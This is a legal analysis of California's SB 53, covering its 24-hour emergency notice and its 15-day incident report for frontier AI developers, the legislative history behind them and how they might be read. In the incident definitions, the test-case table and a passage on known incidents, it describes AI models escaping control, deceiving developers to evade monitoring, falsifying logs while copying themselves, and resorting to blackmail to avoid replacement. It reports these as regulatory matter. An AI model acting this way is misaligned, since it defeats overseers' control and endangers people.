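# California's 24-hour notice rule for dangerous AI incidents under SB 53

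## What does SB 53 require, and why are there two reporting channels?

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law that requires companies building the largest general-purpose AI models to publish how they manage the risk of a catastrophe and to report certain serious incidents to the authorities. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, effective 1 January 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

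A developer that discovers such an incident normally has 15 days to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's emergency management agency. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell an authority that suits the incident within 24 hours of discovering that risk. The law does not name that authority, so the developer has to work out whom to call.

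SB 53 grew out of SB 1047, a 2024 bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have made developers adopt safety measures before training a large model, submit to outside audits and answer to a new state board. Newsom vetoed it and convened an expert group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final report in June 2025. The report recommended, among other things, adverse event reporting, which means collecting accounts of what has gone wrong so that regulators and industry can learn from them. Governments already do this for medical complications and equipment failures. Wiener based SB 53 on the report and made it much lighter than SB 1047. It mostly requires developers to explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risk, and it sets no safety standard.

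The largest companies must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, and send Cal OES regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law also protects employee whistleblowers. Incident reporting takes up only a few paragraphs in one section of the Business and Professions Code.

### Who is covered, and what counts as an incident

Coverage depends on the computing power used in training. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so splitting the work into stages does not bring a model under the threshold. The European Union's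 AI Act sets its threshold for models with "systemic risk" ten times lower, at 10^25.

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. Both reporting duties apply to every frontier developer, but only large ones face civil penalties. At a hearing on 11 September 2025, transcribed by CalMatters in *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener named Google, Meta and OpenAI as examples of companies that would have the heavier obligations. He also told the committee that doing business in California triggers the law, even for a company with its offices elsewhere.

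The law's central concept is catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident, and in that incident the model has to do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
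- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes some risks even when the potential harm is large enough to qualify. It doesn't cover risks from information that anyone could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

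Only a critical safety incident has to be reported, and the law recognises four kinds. The examples below are invented.

1. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury. (Weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs.) Example: thieves copy a model and use the copy to disable a hospital's computers, and a patient dies.
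2. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. Example: a group releases a nerve agent that a model helped it to make, and 80 people are seriously injured.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. Example: an AI agent at a chemical plant keeps running after its operators try to stop it, and a worker suffers burns.
4. A frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a manner that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Example: a model at work inside the company falsifies its activity logs while it copies itself to outside servers.

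### The two channels side by side

Section 22757.13(c) of the law contains both reporting channels. Its first paragraph sets out the 15-day report, and its second sets out the 24-hour notice.

| | 15-day report | 24-hour notice |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The developer discovers any critical safety incident involving one of its frontier models | The developer finds that such an incident threatens to kill or seriously injure someone, and that the danger is imminent |
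| Deadline | 15 days from discovering the incident | 24 hours, apparently from discovering the danger |
| Recipient | Cal OES | An authority appropriate to the nature of the incident, which may be any law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction |
| Form | A reporting mechanism that Cal OES must set up. It covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether internal use of a model was involved | None prescribed |
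| Task for the recipient | Cal OES must review the report and, from 2027, publish yearly anonymised totals. It may pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or state agencies | None |

The 15-day period for reporting an incident starts when the developer discovers it, but SB 53 doesn't say when the 24-hour period for an urgent notice starts. The natural reading is that it starts when the developer discovers the danger, which could be some time after it discovers the incident. For example, a company might learn on Monday that someone had stolen a model, and only on Thursday that the thieves were using it against a hospital.

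A larger difference, shown in the last row of the table, is in the instructions SB 53 gives each recipient. The law assigns Cal OES a task at each step after a report comes in, and members of the public can report incidents through the same mechanism. It gives no instructions to the agency that receives a 24-hour notice. SB 53 does not require a police department that takes the call to open a file or inform Cal OES. Any duties the department has come from other law and its own practice.

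That is a little odd, given why the Legislature wanted reports. In the act's findings, it calls timely reporting essential to keeping public authorities "promptly informed" and says it enables the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively". The act provides an agency and a procedure for monitoring and assessing, but it relies on the developer to find an agency that can respond.

### Where the urgent channel came from

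The bill began with one reporting channel. The 8 July 2025 version gave developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state Attorney General and had no faster route for emergencies.

The change came in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee's staff analysis for the 16 July hearing, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), compared the bill with New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), which had passed both houses of the New York Legislature and was awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's decision. The RAISE Act gave developers 72 hours to report, while SB 53 gave them 15 days. Given this difference, the committee asked whether prompt reporting was necessary for an effective response to a critical incident, and whether the Attorney General was the right authority to respond quickly to an imminent threat.

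There are two reporting channels because the committee questioned who should receive the reports as well as how quickly they should arrive. If speed had been its only concern, it could have copied New York's 72-hour deadline and left the Attorney General as the recipient. But a shorter deadline would not have resolved its doubts about whether that office should receive the reports.

The committee proposed what it called a tiered system of reporting, and Wiener agreed. Developers would first alert "the appropriate law enforcement authority" if, for example, they discovered that a model had helped develop a bioweapon. The committee wrote that such authorities are equipped to act quickly and effectively "in ways the AG may not be". It expected that developers would then still have their 15 days to report to the Attorney General, though the enacted text says this less clearly.

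This makes sense. The 15-day report descends from the working group's idea of adverse event reporting, whose purpose is learning: an office gathers incidents, looks for patterns and publishes totals. A two-week delay does little harm to that work, but it would defeat the purpose of a warning that someone may be about to release a pathogen. The Attorney General's own staffing plans also support the committee's doubt. The floor analysis of a later version, the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), gives the Department of Justice's estimate that the work would require eight positions in its Consumer Protection Section, for attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries. That team could read reports and bring cases, but nobody would expect it to take emergency calls overnight.

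The committee offered much less support for the other half of the argument, that law enforcement would do better. It named no agency and cited no experience of police acting on a warning from an AI company. Its one example, a model that has helped someone make a bioweapon, favors its conclusion because finding a suspect and searching a place are ordinary police work. The bill's list of incidents also included models that escape control or deceive their developers. It is far less obvious what an officer would do in those cases, and the committee did not discuss how the urgent channel would handle them. The Legislature also narrowed the list of reportable incidents in September 2025, and it may no longer include a weapon that someone has made but not yet used.

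The tiered design also had a political advantage, though the committee did not mention it. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies argued that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days, and asked for a flexible timeline that allowed time to investigate. A general 72-hour rule would have intensified their opposition, while a separate rule for imminent danger left the ordinary deadline unchanged. When the same groups wrote again in September, they still objected to the 15-day deadline but not to the 24-hour one, at least in the excerpts the committee printed.

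### "Immediately" and "within 24 hours"

The July analysis describes the new duty in two ways. In its opening summary, the developer must report "within 24 hours", but in the later discussion it must "immediately notify" law enforcement. These are different obligations, and the difference could matter a good deal when there is a threat to life.

The amendment printed at the end of the same document reconciles them, because it required disclosure "as soon as practicable, and in no event later than 24 hours". The duty was to disclose at once, with 24 hours as the outer limit.

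The words "as soon as practicable" in the July text had been removed by the version of 5 September, and the enacted law requires notice only "within 24 hours". A developer that confirms the danger at 9 a.m., could call the police by 10 a.m., and waits until 8 a.m. the next day would have broken the July rule but complies with the enacted law. In its second analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), prepared for the hearing of 11 September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection again wrote that developers must notify law enforcement "immediately". That was a fair summary of the July text but not of the amended bill.

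### From "law enforcement" to "an authority"

The committee's analyses also differ from the statute on who must be notified. The analyses refer to law enforcement, while the statute refers to "an authority" and mentions law enforcement and public safety agencies only as examples. The Legislature appears to have widened the duty.

The amendment printed in July already had the broad wording, which requires notice to an authority appropriate to the nature of the incident, including any law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. The committee's analysis differs from the statute only in its level of detail, because the committee described the duty in shorthand and did so again in September. Neither analysis explains why the drafters chose the broader phrase. They may have chosen it because an incident might call for a public health or cyber-defence agency more than for the police,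 but no document supports this guess.

The bill also changed in smaller ways between July and September. The July draft placed the duty on a "large developer", which the same amendments defined as one with revenue above $100 million. The September text placed it on every frontier developer, so a young company with a very large model and little income must now give notice too. The closing words of the provision also changed. In July the disclosure had to be "in accordance with applicable law", which reads like a reminder to follow other rules, such as those on privacy, when disclosing. The enacted phrase is "as required by law", which could mean the same thing, or could direct the developer to whichever authority another statute already requires it to tell. The committee did not comment on the change.

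### From the Attorney General to Cal OES

The recipient of the ordinary report changed late in the bill's passage, from the Attorney General to Cal OES. *CA SB53*, the bill history on LegiScan's online legislative tracker, shows that the Assembly amended the bill on 17 July, 2 September and 5 September 2025. In the floor analysis of the 2 September version, titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) by the California Legislature, developers still report critical safety incidents to the Attorney General. In the next floor analysis, which has the same title and covers the 5 September version, they report to Cal OES.

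None of the legislative documents from that week explains why the incident reports were transferred. The committee's September analysis lists thirteen ways the bill had narrowed since July, but the transfer is not among them. The list does include removing the Attorney General's power to redefine who is covered, and sending assessments of internally used models to Cal OES in confidence instead of publishing them. At the hearing on 11 September, Wiener told members that he had worked "intensively with stakeholders including the administration". Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, likewise attributed the final amendments to negotiations with the Governor's administration and others. Wiener mentioned Cal OES only as the recipient of the confidential assessments, and no member asked him about the incident reports.

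The transfer may have been meant to save money. The Department of Justice had estimated its costs at about $1.1 million in the first fiscal year and $2 million a year after that, and had warned that it could not absorb them. But the estimate for Cal OES was also possibly in the low millions of dollars a year, plus a significant one-time cost to set up the reporting system, so the transfer did not obviously save anything. The administration may have preferred an office under the Governor to one under a separately elected Attorney General. Or the drafters, having settled on Cal OES for the confidential assessments, may have wanted a single office for everything. Any of these explanations would fit what Wiener and Billen told the committee, and nothing in the documents favours one over another.

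Replacing the Attorney General with Cal OES weakened the case for having two channels. The committee had based that case on the limits of a prosecutor's office. In September it made the same argument about Cal OES, writing that law enforcement could respond swiftly "in ways OES may not be". That claim is harder to accept about an emergency services agency. Cal OES also houses the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which *SB 53* (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2025) describes as the central hub of the state government's cybersecurity work, with a role in sharing information among agencies. If the bill had named Cal OES from the start, the Legislature might well have settled for one recipient and two deadlines. The committee did not reopen the question, and the two-channel structure it had designed around the Attorney General became law with Cal OES in that role.

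### Summaries that get the recipient wrong

Some summaries of SB 53 describe a simpler law with one recipient and two deadlines. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses wrote that the bill sets up a reporting system "through OES" in which developers report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, which implies that both reports go to Cal OES. Its analysis quotes an outdated statement from Wiener's office in which incidents go to the Attorney General, so it gives two recipients for the ordinary report and the wrong one for the urgent notice.

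Other accounts omit the 24-hour notice. Senator Scott Wiener's office lists incident reports to Cal OES within 15 days among the bill's provisions, but no faster route. Anthropic, the only frontier developer among the bill's registered supporters, gave only the 15-day deadline in its letter to the committee. Even the Legislative Counsel's official summary, printed above the text of the enacted bill, describes the Cal OES mechanism but not the 24-hour notice. Morrison Foerster's summary is the most exact of the published ones cited here, largely because it repeats the statute's wording on the recipient almost unchanged.

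A compliance team that relied on the Senate's mistaken description would send an urgent warning to the Cal OES reporting mechanism, which the legislature created for reports due in 15 days, and might assume it had met its duty. It might be right, since Cal OES is arguably a public safety agency and the statute does not exclude it as a recipient. But the developer would still have to show that Cal OES was the appropriate authority for that incident, which would be difficult if the danger was a man with a pathogen in a rented laboratory.

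## Which incidents trigger the 24-hour notice?

SB 53 requires the 24-hour notice only if a critical safety incident has already occurred and puts someone's life or health at risk in the near future. The notice requirement is not a general duty to warn people of danger. For example, if a developer learns that a man has a pathogen in a rented laboratory but hasn't hurt anybody yet, SB 53 probably doesn't require it to notify anyone.

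### The parts of the trigger

The rule takes up a single sentence of the act. Under the text that the California Legislature enacted, a developer owes a notice once it learns that a critical safety incident has created an "imminent" danger of death or "serious physical injury". That breaks down into four conditions:

1. An event has occurred that fits one of the four kinds of critical safety incident.
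2. The event creates a risk that someone will die or suffer serious physical injury.
3. The risk is imminent.
4. The developer has discovered that this is so.

A danger to one person is enough to meet the second condition. The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion are part of the definition of catastrophic risk, not of this condition. A threat to property alone never triggers the 24-hour notice, however large the potential loss. The act doesn't define "serious physical injury" or "bodily injury", the milder-sounding phrase in its list of incidents. So a cut hand might make an event a critical safety incident, but the 24-hour notice would apply only if the event threatened much worse harm.

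The law also leaves unclear whether the 24-hour notice covers only a company's own models. The 15-day report covers incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", but the sentence on the 24-hour notice lacks those words. Read literally, it would require a company to give notice if it discovered that a competitor's model was about to cause a death. The drafters probably assumed the same limit applied, since they wrote the 24-hour notice as an exception to the 15-day rule.

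The first condition excludes the most incidents. Weight theft and loss of control count only if someone dies or is injured, and a catastrophic risk counts only once it has caused harm. In all these cases, the 24-hour notice therefore concerns further harm. Suppose an agent escapes its operators' control in a hospital network and a patient dies. If the agent is still in the network and other patients depend on the same machines, the developer has 24 hours to tell an authority. If the hospital has already disconnected everything and nobody else is in danger, the developer only has to file the 15-day report.

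Unlike the other incidents, deception can qualify before anyone gets hurt. The model has to deceive its own developer, not just a user or a cloud provider, in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception has to happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", so deception during a test of something else, such as coding ability, may still qualify. The manner of the deception also has to demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The act gives no baseline for the increase, so the developer has to decide what level of risk to compare it with.

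Some well-known examples of deceptive AI would fail this test. In its July 2025 analysis of the bill, the Assembly privacy committee described how OpenAI's GPT-4 claimed to be a person with poor eyesight to try to get a hired worker to solve a puzzle meant to block bots, and how an Anthropic model resorted to blackmail after learning that an engineer was about to replace it. The committee noted that both incidents happened in research settings. GPT-4 also deceived the worker rather than OpenAI.

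Even deception that qualifies triggers the 24-hour notice only if it also puts someone in imminent danger. A model could easily show a greater chance of catastrophe next year without endangering anyone this week. The developer would then have to report the incident to Cal OES within 15 days, but would not have to give the 24-hour notice.

### How the definition shrank in 2025

The trigger was much wider in the version of the bill the committee proposed in July 2025. The table compares that version with the text that became law.

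| | July 2025, with the committee's amendments | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | Any unauthorised access to a foundation model's weights, or their modification or removal | The same events, for a frontier model, but only if death or bodily injury results |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Harm from a risk that has come about, where the risk could arise from a single incident, a scheme or a course of conduct | The same harm, but the risk must concern a single incident |
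| Cyberattacks, as part of catastrophic risk | The model is able to conduct an attack or assist in one | The model itself carries out the attack, with no meaningful human oversight |
| Loss of control | Causes death, bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property | Causes death or bodily injury |
| Deception | Any use of deception against the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit it | The same, but it must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |
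| Dangerous capability | The model reaches, for the first time, a danger threshold that its developer has set | Not an incident |

The exclusion of theft without injury has drawn more criticism than any other change. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, dates it to the amendments of 5 September. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, told its reporter that theft matters in itself because a stolen model may keep some of its safeguards at first, but someone with full control of it can train them away. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, called the theft of weights a "huge, huge red flag" and argued that it leads to the injuries. By her argument, if notice is required only after an injury, the warning comes after the point when it would help most.

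Nobody has officially explained the change in detail. The committee wrote in its September analysis that the bill had been narrowed to address opposition concerns, and that one change limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". When the Public Press asked Senator Scott Wiener's staff why the amendments were made and who had made individual edits, a spokesperson said they were unable to answer.

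The surviving objections from industry groups concern the 15-day report and the penalties. But the report and the 24-hour notice use the same definition of a critical safety incident, so narrowing it for the report also narrowed it for the notice. The committee doesn't seem to have noticed this, since its September analysis repeated almost word for word the July example of an emergency, a developer's discovery that its model "helped develop a bioweapon".

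The July version of the bill plausibly covered that example. Under the committee's amendments, a model reaching one of its danger thresholds for the first time was enough to count as a critical safety incident, and a developer that found its model had helped someone build a weapon might well conclude that this had happened. The September version dropped the threshold clause, so the example could qualify only through harm, which a weapon stored in a freezer has not caused.

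A wider definition of a critical safety incident remains in the act's whistleblower chapter, in the Labor Code, where weight theft counts if it results in damage to or loss of property. That definition helps determine which employees the chapter protects, but it doesn't extend the reporting duty. The Legislature adopted both definitions in the same bill, which makes it harder to argue that the reporting chapter's injury requirement was a mistake.

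Summaries of the law are sometimes imprecise about these limits. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* includes major property damage among the results that make a loss of control reportable, which was in the bill in July but isn't in the enacted text. It also presents expert help with a weapon as a catastrophic risk regardless of the casualty and damage figures, but under the statute the help must come with a foreseeable and material risk of harm on that scale. A press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office gives "model-enabled CBRN threats" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) as an example of what developers must report, but the enacted definition omits threats, so a threat is reportable only if another kind of incident covers it.

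### Two instructions for reading the act

Several phrases in the trigger have more than one plausible meaning, and two general clauses in the act help to choose between them. One provides that the act "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes". The other provides that the act's duties add to those under other laws, so complying with SB 53 doesn't excuse a developer from them.

The purposes described in the findings at the start of the act mostly favor early warning. They include keeping authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". The committee likewise wrote that the reporting mechanism was meant to catch potential harms "before escalating into catastrophes". On the other hand, the findings include a warning against burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, though the law mostly doesn't cover those companies.

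A court construing the law liberally can choose between two ordinary meanings of a phrase, but it can't read theft "that results in death or bodily injury" to include theft that only might cause them.

### Does catastrophic harm have to reach 50 people?

One kind of incident is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". A risk is catastrophic only if it could cause more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, but it isn't clear whether the actual harm has to reach those figures.

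The argument that it does is that a risk of more than 50 casualties materialises when there are more than 50 casualties, just as a risk of flooding materialises when there is a flood. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses seems to have read the bill this way, because it described catastrophic risks as "events causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage". This reading also gives companies a threshold they can measure.

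On the other reading, the number describes how dangerous the situation was, and an incident occurs when that danger becomes real and hurts someone. Suppose a model helps a group make a nerve agent that could easily kill hundreds. The group releases it in a station, but the wind carries most of it away and three people die. This would count as an incident, because the catastrophic risk existed and led to a release that caused harm.

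The second reading seems to fit the words better. If "materialization" already means 51 casualties, then "harm resulting from" it is an odd way to describe those same casualties. The first reading also sits oddly with the rule for loss of control, where one injury is enough, because a burned worker would then be a critical safety incident but 40 deaths from a nerve agent would not. The second reading suits an urgent notice far better too, since under the first a developer watching an attack unfold could wait for the death toll to pass 50 before it had to warn anyone. Still, a company's lawyers could defend the first reading in good faith.

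### When does the clock start?

The rule is most naturally read as starting the 24 hours when the developer learns of the danger, because the condition for the deadline begins "If a frontier developer discovers that".

The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) words the rule slightly differently in its summary, saying the developer must act if it "discovers a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk". This suggests that the 24 hours start when the developer discovers the incident. Often the two wordings give the same deadline, because the danger is obvious from the outset. But if the developer learned of the danger only days after discovering the incident, the deadline under Mayer Brown's wording could pass before the developer knew that anything was urgent. Nobody can comply with a deadline like that, so the statute's own wording is the more natural and sensible guide.

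It is harder to say how much a company must know before it has "discovered" the danger. A monitoring engineer may see alarming logs on Monday morning, a manager may confirm them that evening, and the legal department may take until Wednesday to decide that the event fits the definition. On a narrow view, the company discovers the danger only when the people responsible for that decision know about it. A wider view treats the engineer's knowledge as the company's, so the 24 hours start even if no one has yet recognized that the event fits the legal definition.

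Some laws define when an incident is discovered. The federal rules on health data, for example, treat a breach as discovered on the first day an organisation knew of it or would have known with reasonable diligence. SB 53 has no such clause, which makes it difficult to hold a company responsible for danger it merely ought to have noticed. But the Legislature let developers amend a 15-day report when they discover more information, which only makes sense if discovery can come before the facts are complete. For the urgent notice, it would be sensible to count the 24 hours from when someone responsible for safety knows facts that plainly show an imminent danger, without waiting for lawyers to review them. A company that set up its procedures to keep such facts from anyone responsible for safety would be in a weak position under a liberal construction of the law, though it might still win.

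### How near is "imminent"?

SB 53 doesn't define "imminent", and neither California nor federal law ties the word to a fixed number of hours or days. Its meaning depends on the legal consequences of calling something imminent.

California courts read "imminent" strictly in self-defence cases. In *In re Christian S.* (1994), the state Supreme Court held that the danger must require an instant response, and that fear of future harm is not enough, however likely the harm is. If that test applied here, a stolen model held by people planning an attack for next week would not pose an imminent risk.

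Federal safety law defines imminence more loosely. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), a case about hazardous waste, the US Supreme Court required the threat to exist now but allowed its effects to come later. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, a workplace danger is imminent if it could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm immediately, or before the ordinary enforcement process can remove it.

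The workplace test works well for SB 53, because SB 53 also has an ordinary process, the 15-day report. A danger would then be imminent if someone could reasonably be expected to die or suffer serious injury before that report could lead to any action. That would include next week's attack, but not a general worry that a deceptive model might one day do something terrible.

The self-defence cases read "imminent" strictly because the person invoking it wants to justify killing somebody. The 24-hour rule only requires the developer to contact an authority, and a mistaken report does much less harm than a mistaken killing. The liberal-construction clause also supports a less strict reading. But a developer can't ignore the word altogether, because the Legislature plainly meant some dangers to be reported through the slower channel.

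### Does "as required by law" empty the duty?

The developer must send the notice to an authority that is appropriate based on the nature of the incident "and as required by law". Those last words could be read to mean that the developer owes a notice only where another statute already requires one, which would nearly abolish the duty. A lawyer could add that the July draft said "in accordance with applicable law", which is clearly about how to disclose, and that the drafters must have had a reason for changing the wording to "required".

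This reading is weak. The sentence contains a command that the developer "shall disclose" the incident within 24 hours, and that command would add almost nothing if it merely repeated duties found elsewhere. The reading also fits badly with the cumulative-duties clause, under which SB 53 adds to other law. And a court instructed to construe the act liberally would be unlikely to choose the one meaning that leaves no incidents subject to the 24-hour notice.

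The phrase more likely helps determine who must be notified. The authority has to be appropriate to the incident, and if another statute names an agency for that type of incident, the developer has to notify that agency. The phrase may also carry over the July draft's reminder to obey other laws when disclosing. Under either reading, the developer has to give notice even if no other law requires it.

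### Six test cases

The table applies these readings to six situations. It takes "imminent" in the looser sense, and assumes that the developer knows the facts.

| Situation | Is it a critical safety incident? | Is a 24-hour notice due? |
|---|---|---|
| A developer detects that its model helped someone make a bioweapon, and nobody has released it | Probably not, because no harm has occurred | Probably not, however close the release |
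| An autonomous agent attacks a hospital's computers and one patient dies | Yes if the agent escaped control or runs on stolen weights. If a criminal set it loose on purpose, only if catastrophic harm can fall short of 50 casualties | Yes, if it is an incident and other patients remain in danger |
| Thieves copy a model's weights and have injured nobody | No | No, even if the thieves are dangerous |
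| A user tells a chatbot about a planned shooting | No | No |
| A model inside the company deceives its developer to avoid monitoring | Yes, if this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Only if someone's life or health is in near danger |
| A model is running on outside servers beyond its developer's control | Not until someone dies or is injured, unless it got out by deceiving the developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Only if it is an incident and someone is in near danger |

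The bioweapon case is the most uncomfortable because it is the committee's own example with one added fact, that nobody has used the weapon. The committee didn't specify whether anyone had. If the maker has already infected someone, there is harm, and a developer that accepts the lower reading of catastrophic harm must give notice. Before that, a lawyer arguing for a duty would have to rely on the committee's stated expectation. Courts do consult committee analyses when a statute is ambiguous, but it is hard to see the word "harm" as ambiguous enough to cover a weapon nobody has used.

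In the hospital case, the answer depends largely on what the human asked the agent to do and how closely they supervised it. If a user asked for routine maintenance and the agent attacked the network instead, the user has lost control of it and a single death is enough. If a criminal asked for the attack and got it, the agent did as it was told, so no one lost control of it. The attack could still fall under the cyberattack branch of catastrophic risk if the criminal gave the agent no meaningful supervision, but that branch also requires a foreseeable risk of more than 50 casualties (or of $1 billion in damage), so the dispute about the number matters. If a human hacker directed every step and used the model only as an assistant, the enacted definition probably doesn't apply unless the weights were stolen.

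The shooting is excluded for a more basic reason. Help from a model counts toward catastrophic risk only when it concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The branch that mentions murder covers what a model itself does without meaningful human oversight, and here a human would do the shooting. So even a completed attack with 60 victims, planned in detail with a chatbot, would fall outside the definition. Wiener acknowledged limits of this sort at the September hearing. In the transcript published by CalMatters, he mentioned models that had tried to get children to kill themselves and said that such cases "may or may not fall into the definitions in this bill".

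### Is the narrow trigger a good idea?

Injury gives a company something definite to look for. A company can usually find out whether a patient died, but it often can't tell whether a conversation about pathogens reveals a real plot. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, raised a broader form of this concern in a letter excerpted in the Assembly floor analysis of the 2 September version. It feared that companies would face investigation over assumptions about "what a model might enable rather than what it has demonstrably done". Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so a vague trigger would also give them a reason to report everything. Police who received hundreds of empty warnings would soon learn to ignore them, and some of those warnings would be about innocent people.

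Developers can also do more than a narrow duty requires. Federal communications law generally allows an online provider to tell the authorities about an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, whether or not a state requires it. The cumulative-duties clause also preserves any duty to warn that a company has under other law.

These are good reasons for some limit, but they don't justify requiring an injury first. That requirement excludes many of the cases in which the developer knows something nobody else does. When a patient has died in a cyberattack, the hospital already knows about the attack and has presumably called for help, though the developer can still add useful information, such as that the same agent is inside two other hospitals. But when a user has spent a month getting a model's help with a pathogen, the developer may be the only party outside the plot with evidence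 of it.

The risk of false alarms also doesn't explain why the 24-hour notice and the 15-day report need the same definition. The 15-day report is meant for collecting statistics and lessons, so it may be reasonable to count only events that hurt someone or came close to a catastrophe. The 24-hour notice already requires that the danger be imminent and threaten death or serious injury. Even without the injury requirement, that test would exclude a stolen model with no sign of a planned attack, as well as most worrying conversations. The Legislature could have applied the notice to any imminent danger of that gravity in which a frontier model played a material part, and kept the narrower list for the 15-day report. New York's bill, as the Public Press describes it, made evidence of an increased risk of critical harm enough to trigger a report.

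The Legislature did protect earlier warnings in the whistleblower chapter. An employee responsible for managing these risks may go to a federal authority if she has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt. If she called the FBI about the unreleased bioweapon, the law could well protect her from retaliation, though it probably didn't require her employer to make the same call.

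## What must a notice say, who may see it, and does the 15-day report still follow?

A developer that has given a 24-hour notice probably must still send Cal OES the ordinary report within 15 days, though the wording of SB 53 leaves some doubt. The act doesn't specify what the notice must contain. It exempts incident reports sent to Cal OES from public-records requests, but the exemption doesn't cover a notice sent to a police or health department.

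### Does the notice replace the 15-day report?

SB 53 makes the duty to report to Cal OES "subject to" the paragraph on the 24-hour notice, which leaves doubt about whether the 15-day report is still required after a notice. Lawyers normally use "subject to" to say which of two rules wins if they conflict, but the phrase doesn't settle whether these two do.

On one reading, the 24-hour notice replaces the 15-day report when an incident is urgent, so a developer that has warned the police has done everything the section requires. Several summaries lean this way. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* (2025) gives developers 15 days "unless" the risk is imminent, and the Future of Privacy Forum describes the 15 days as "shortened to 24 hours". Brookings' *What Is California’s AI Safety Law*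 also treats the two deadlines as alternatives, and wrongly says both disclosures go to Cal OES. The textual argument for this reading is decent. If a developer always owes both disclosures, the statute's words "subject to" seem to have no effect, and courts try to avoid readings that make some of a statute's words useless.

But the words still have an effect if a developer owes both the 24-hour notice and the 15-day report. They prevent it from arguing that the 15-day deadline for reporting any incident lets it wait while someone's life is in danger. A developer can also comply with both duties.

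Other parts of the section also favor requiring both the 24-hour notice and the 15-day report. The duty to report to Cal OES covers "any" critical safety incident, and the yearly totals that Cal OES must publish would be of little use if they left out the most urgent cases. If the notice replaced the report, the result would also depend on how quickly a company files, which is hard to justify. Suppose a developer discovers an incident on 1 June and learns on 10 June that it has put people in imminent danger. If the developer filed its report on 5 June, Cal OES already has it. If the developer had not yet filed, the new danger would mean it no longer had to.

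The legislative history mostly supports the same reading. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that after alerting law enforcement, developers would "then still have 15 days" to report to the Attorney General, the recipient under that draft. The July draft clearly supported this, because it set out two separate duties and made neither subject to the other. In September the committee repeated the sentence in its analysis of the text that became law, with Cal OES as the recipient.

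That repetition is weaker evidence than it looks. The committee seems to have reused the paragraph from July, since the text still contains the outdated terms "large developers" and "immediately". The opening summary of the September analysis also says that developers have 15 days "unless" the threat is imminent.

California courts start with the words of a statute and turn to documents like these when the words are unclear. In *Hutnick v. United States Fidelity & Guaranty* (1988), the state Supreme Court accepted committee reports for this purpose. They are evidence of what the Legislature intended, but they can't override clear text. In *J.A. Jones Construction v. Superior Court* (1994), a Court of Appeal added that it is wisest to rely on legislative history only when that history is itself unambiguous. The history here is not entirely unambiguous, but the committee's detailed passage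 answers the exact question, while its summary compresses two duties into one sentence. Together with the act's instruction to construe it liberally, the detailed passage should be enough for a court to find that the developer owes both duties.

If a court disagreed, Cal OES might never hear of the most serious incidents. A developer could tell a county sheriff that an AI agent was out of control in a hospital network, and SB 53 would not require either of them to tell the state. The incident would be missing from the yearly totals, and the Attorney General, who alone can sue for penalties, might not learn of it. A company that wanted to hide an incident from the state would have a reason to call the danger imminent.

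A cautious developer will file both the 24-hour notice and the 15-day report. The report is short, and a large developer that wrongly fails to file it risks a civil penalty. The call to the police doesn't restart the 15 days, so the report in the example above is due on 16 June, though the committee's wording suggests that the call might restart them.

### What the notice has to contain

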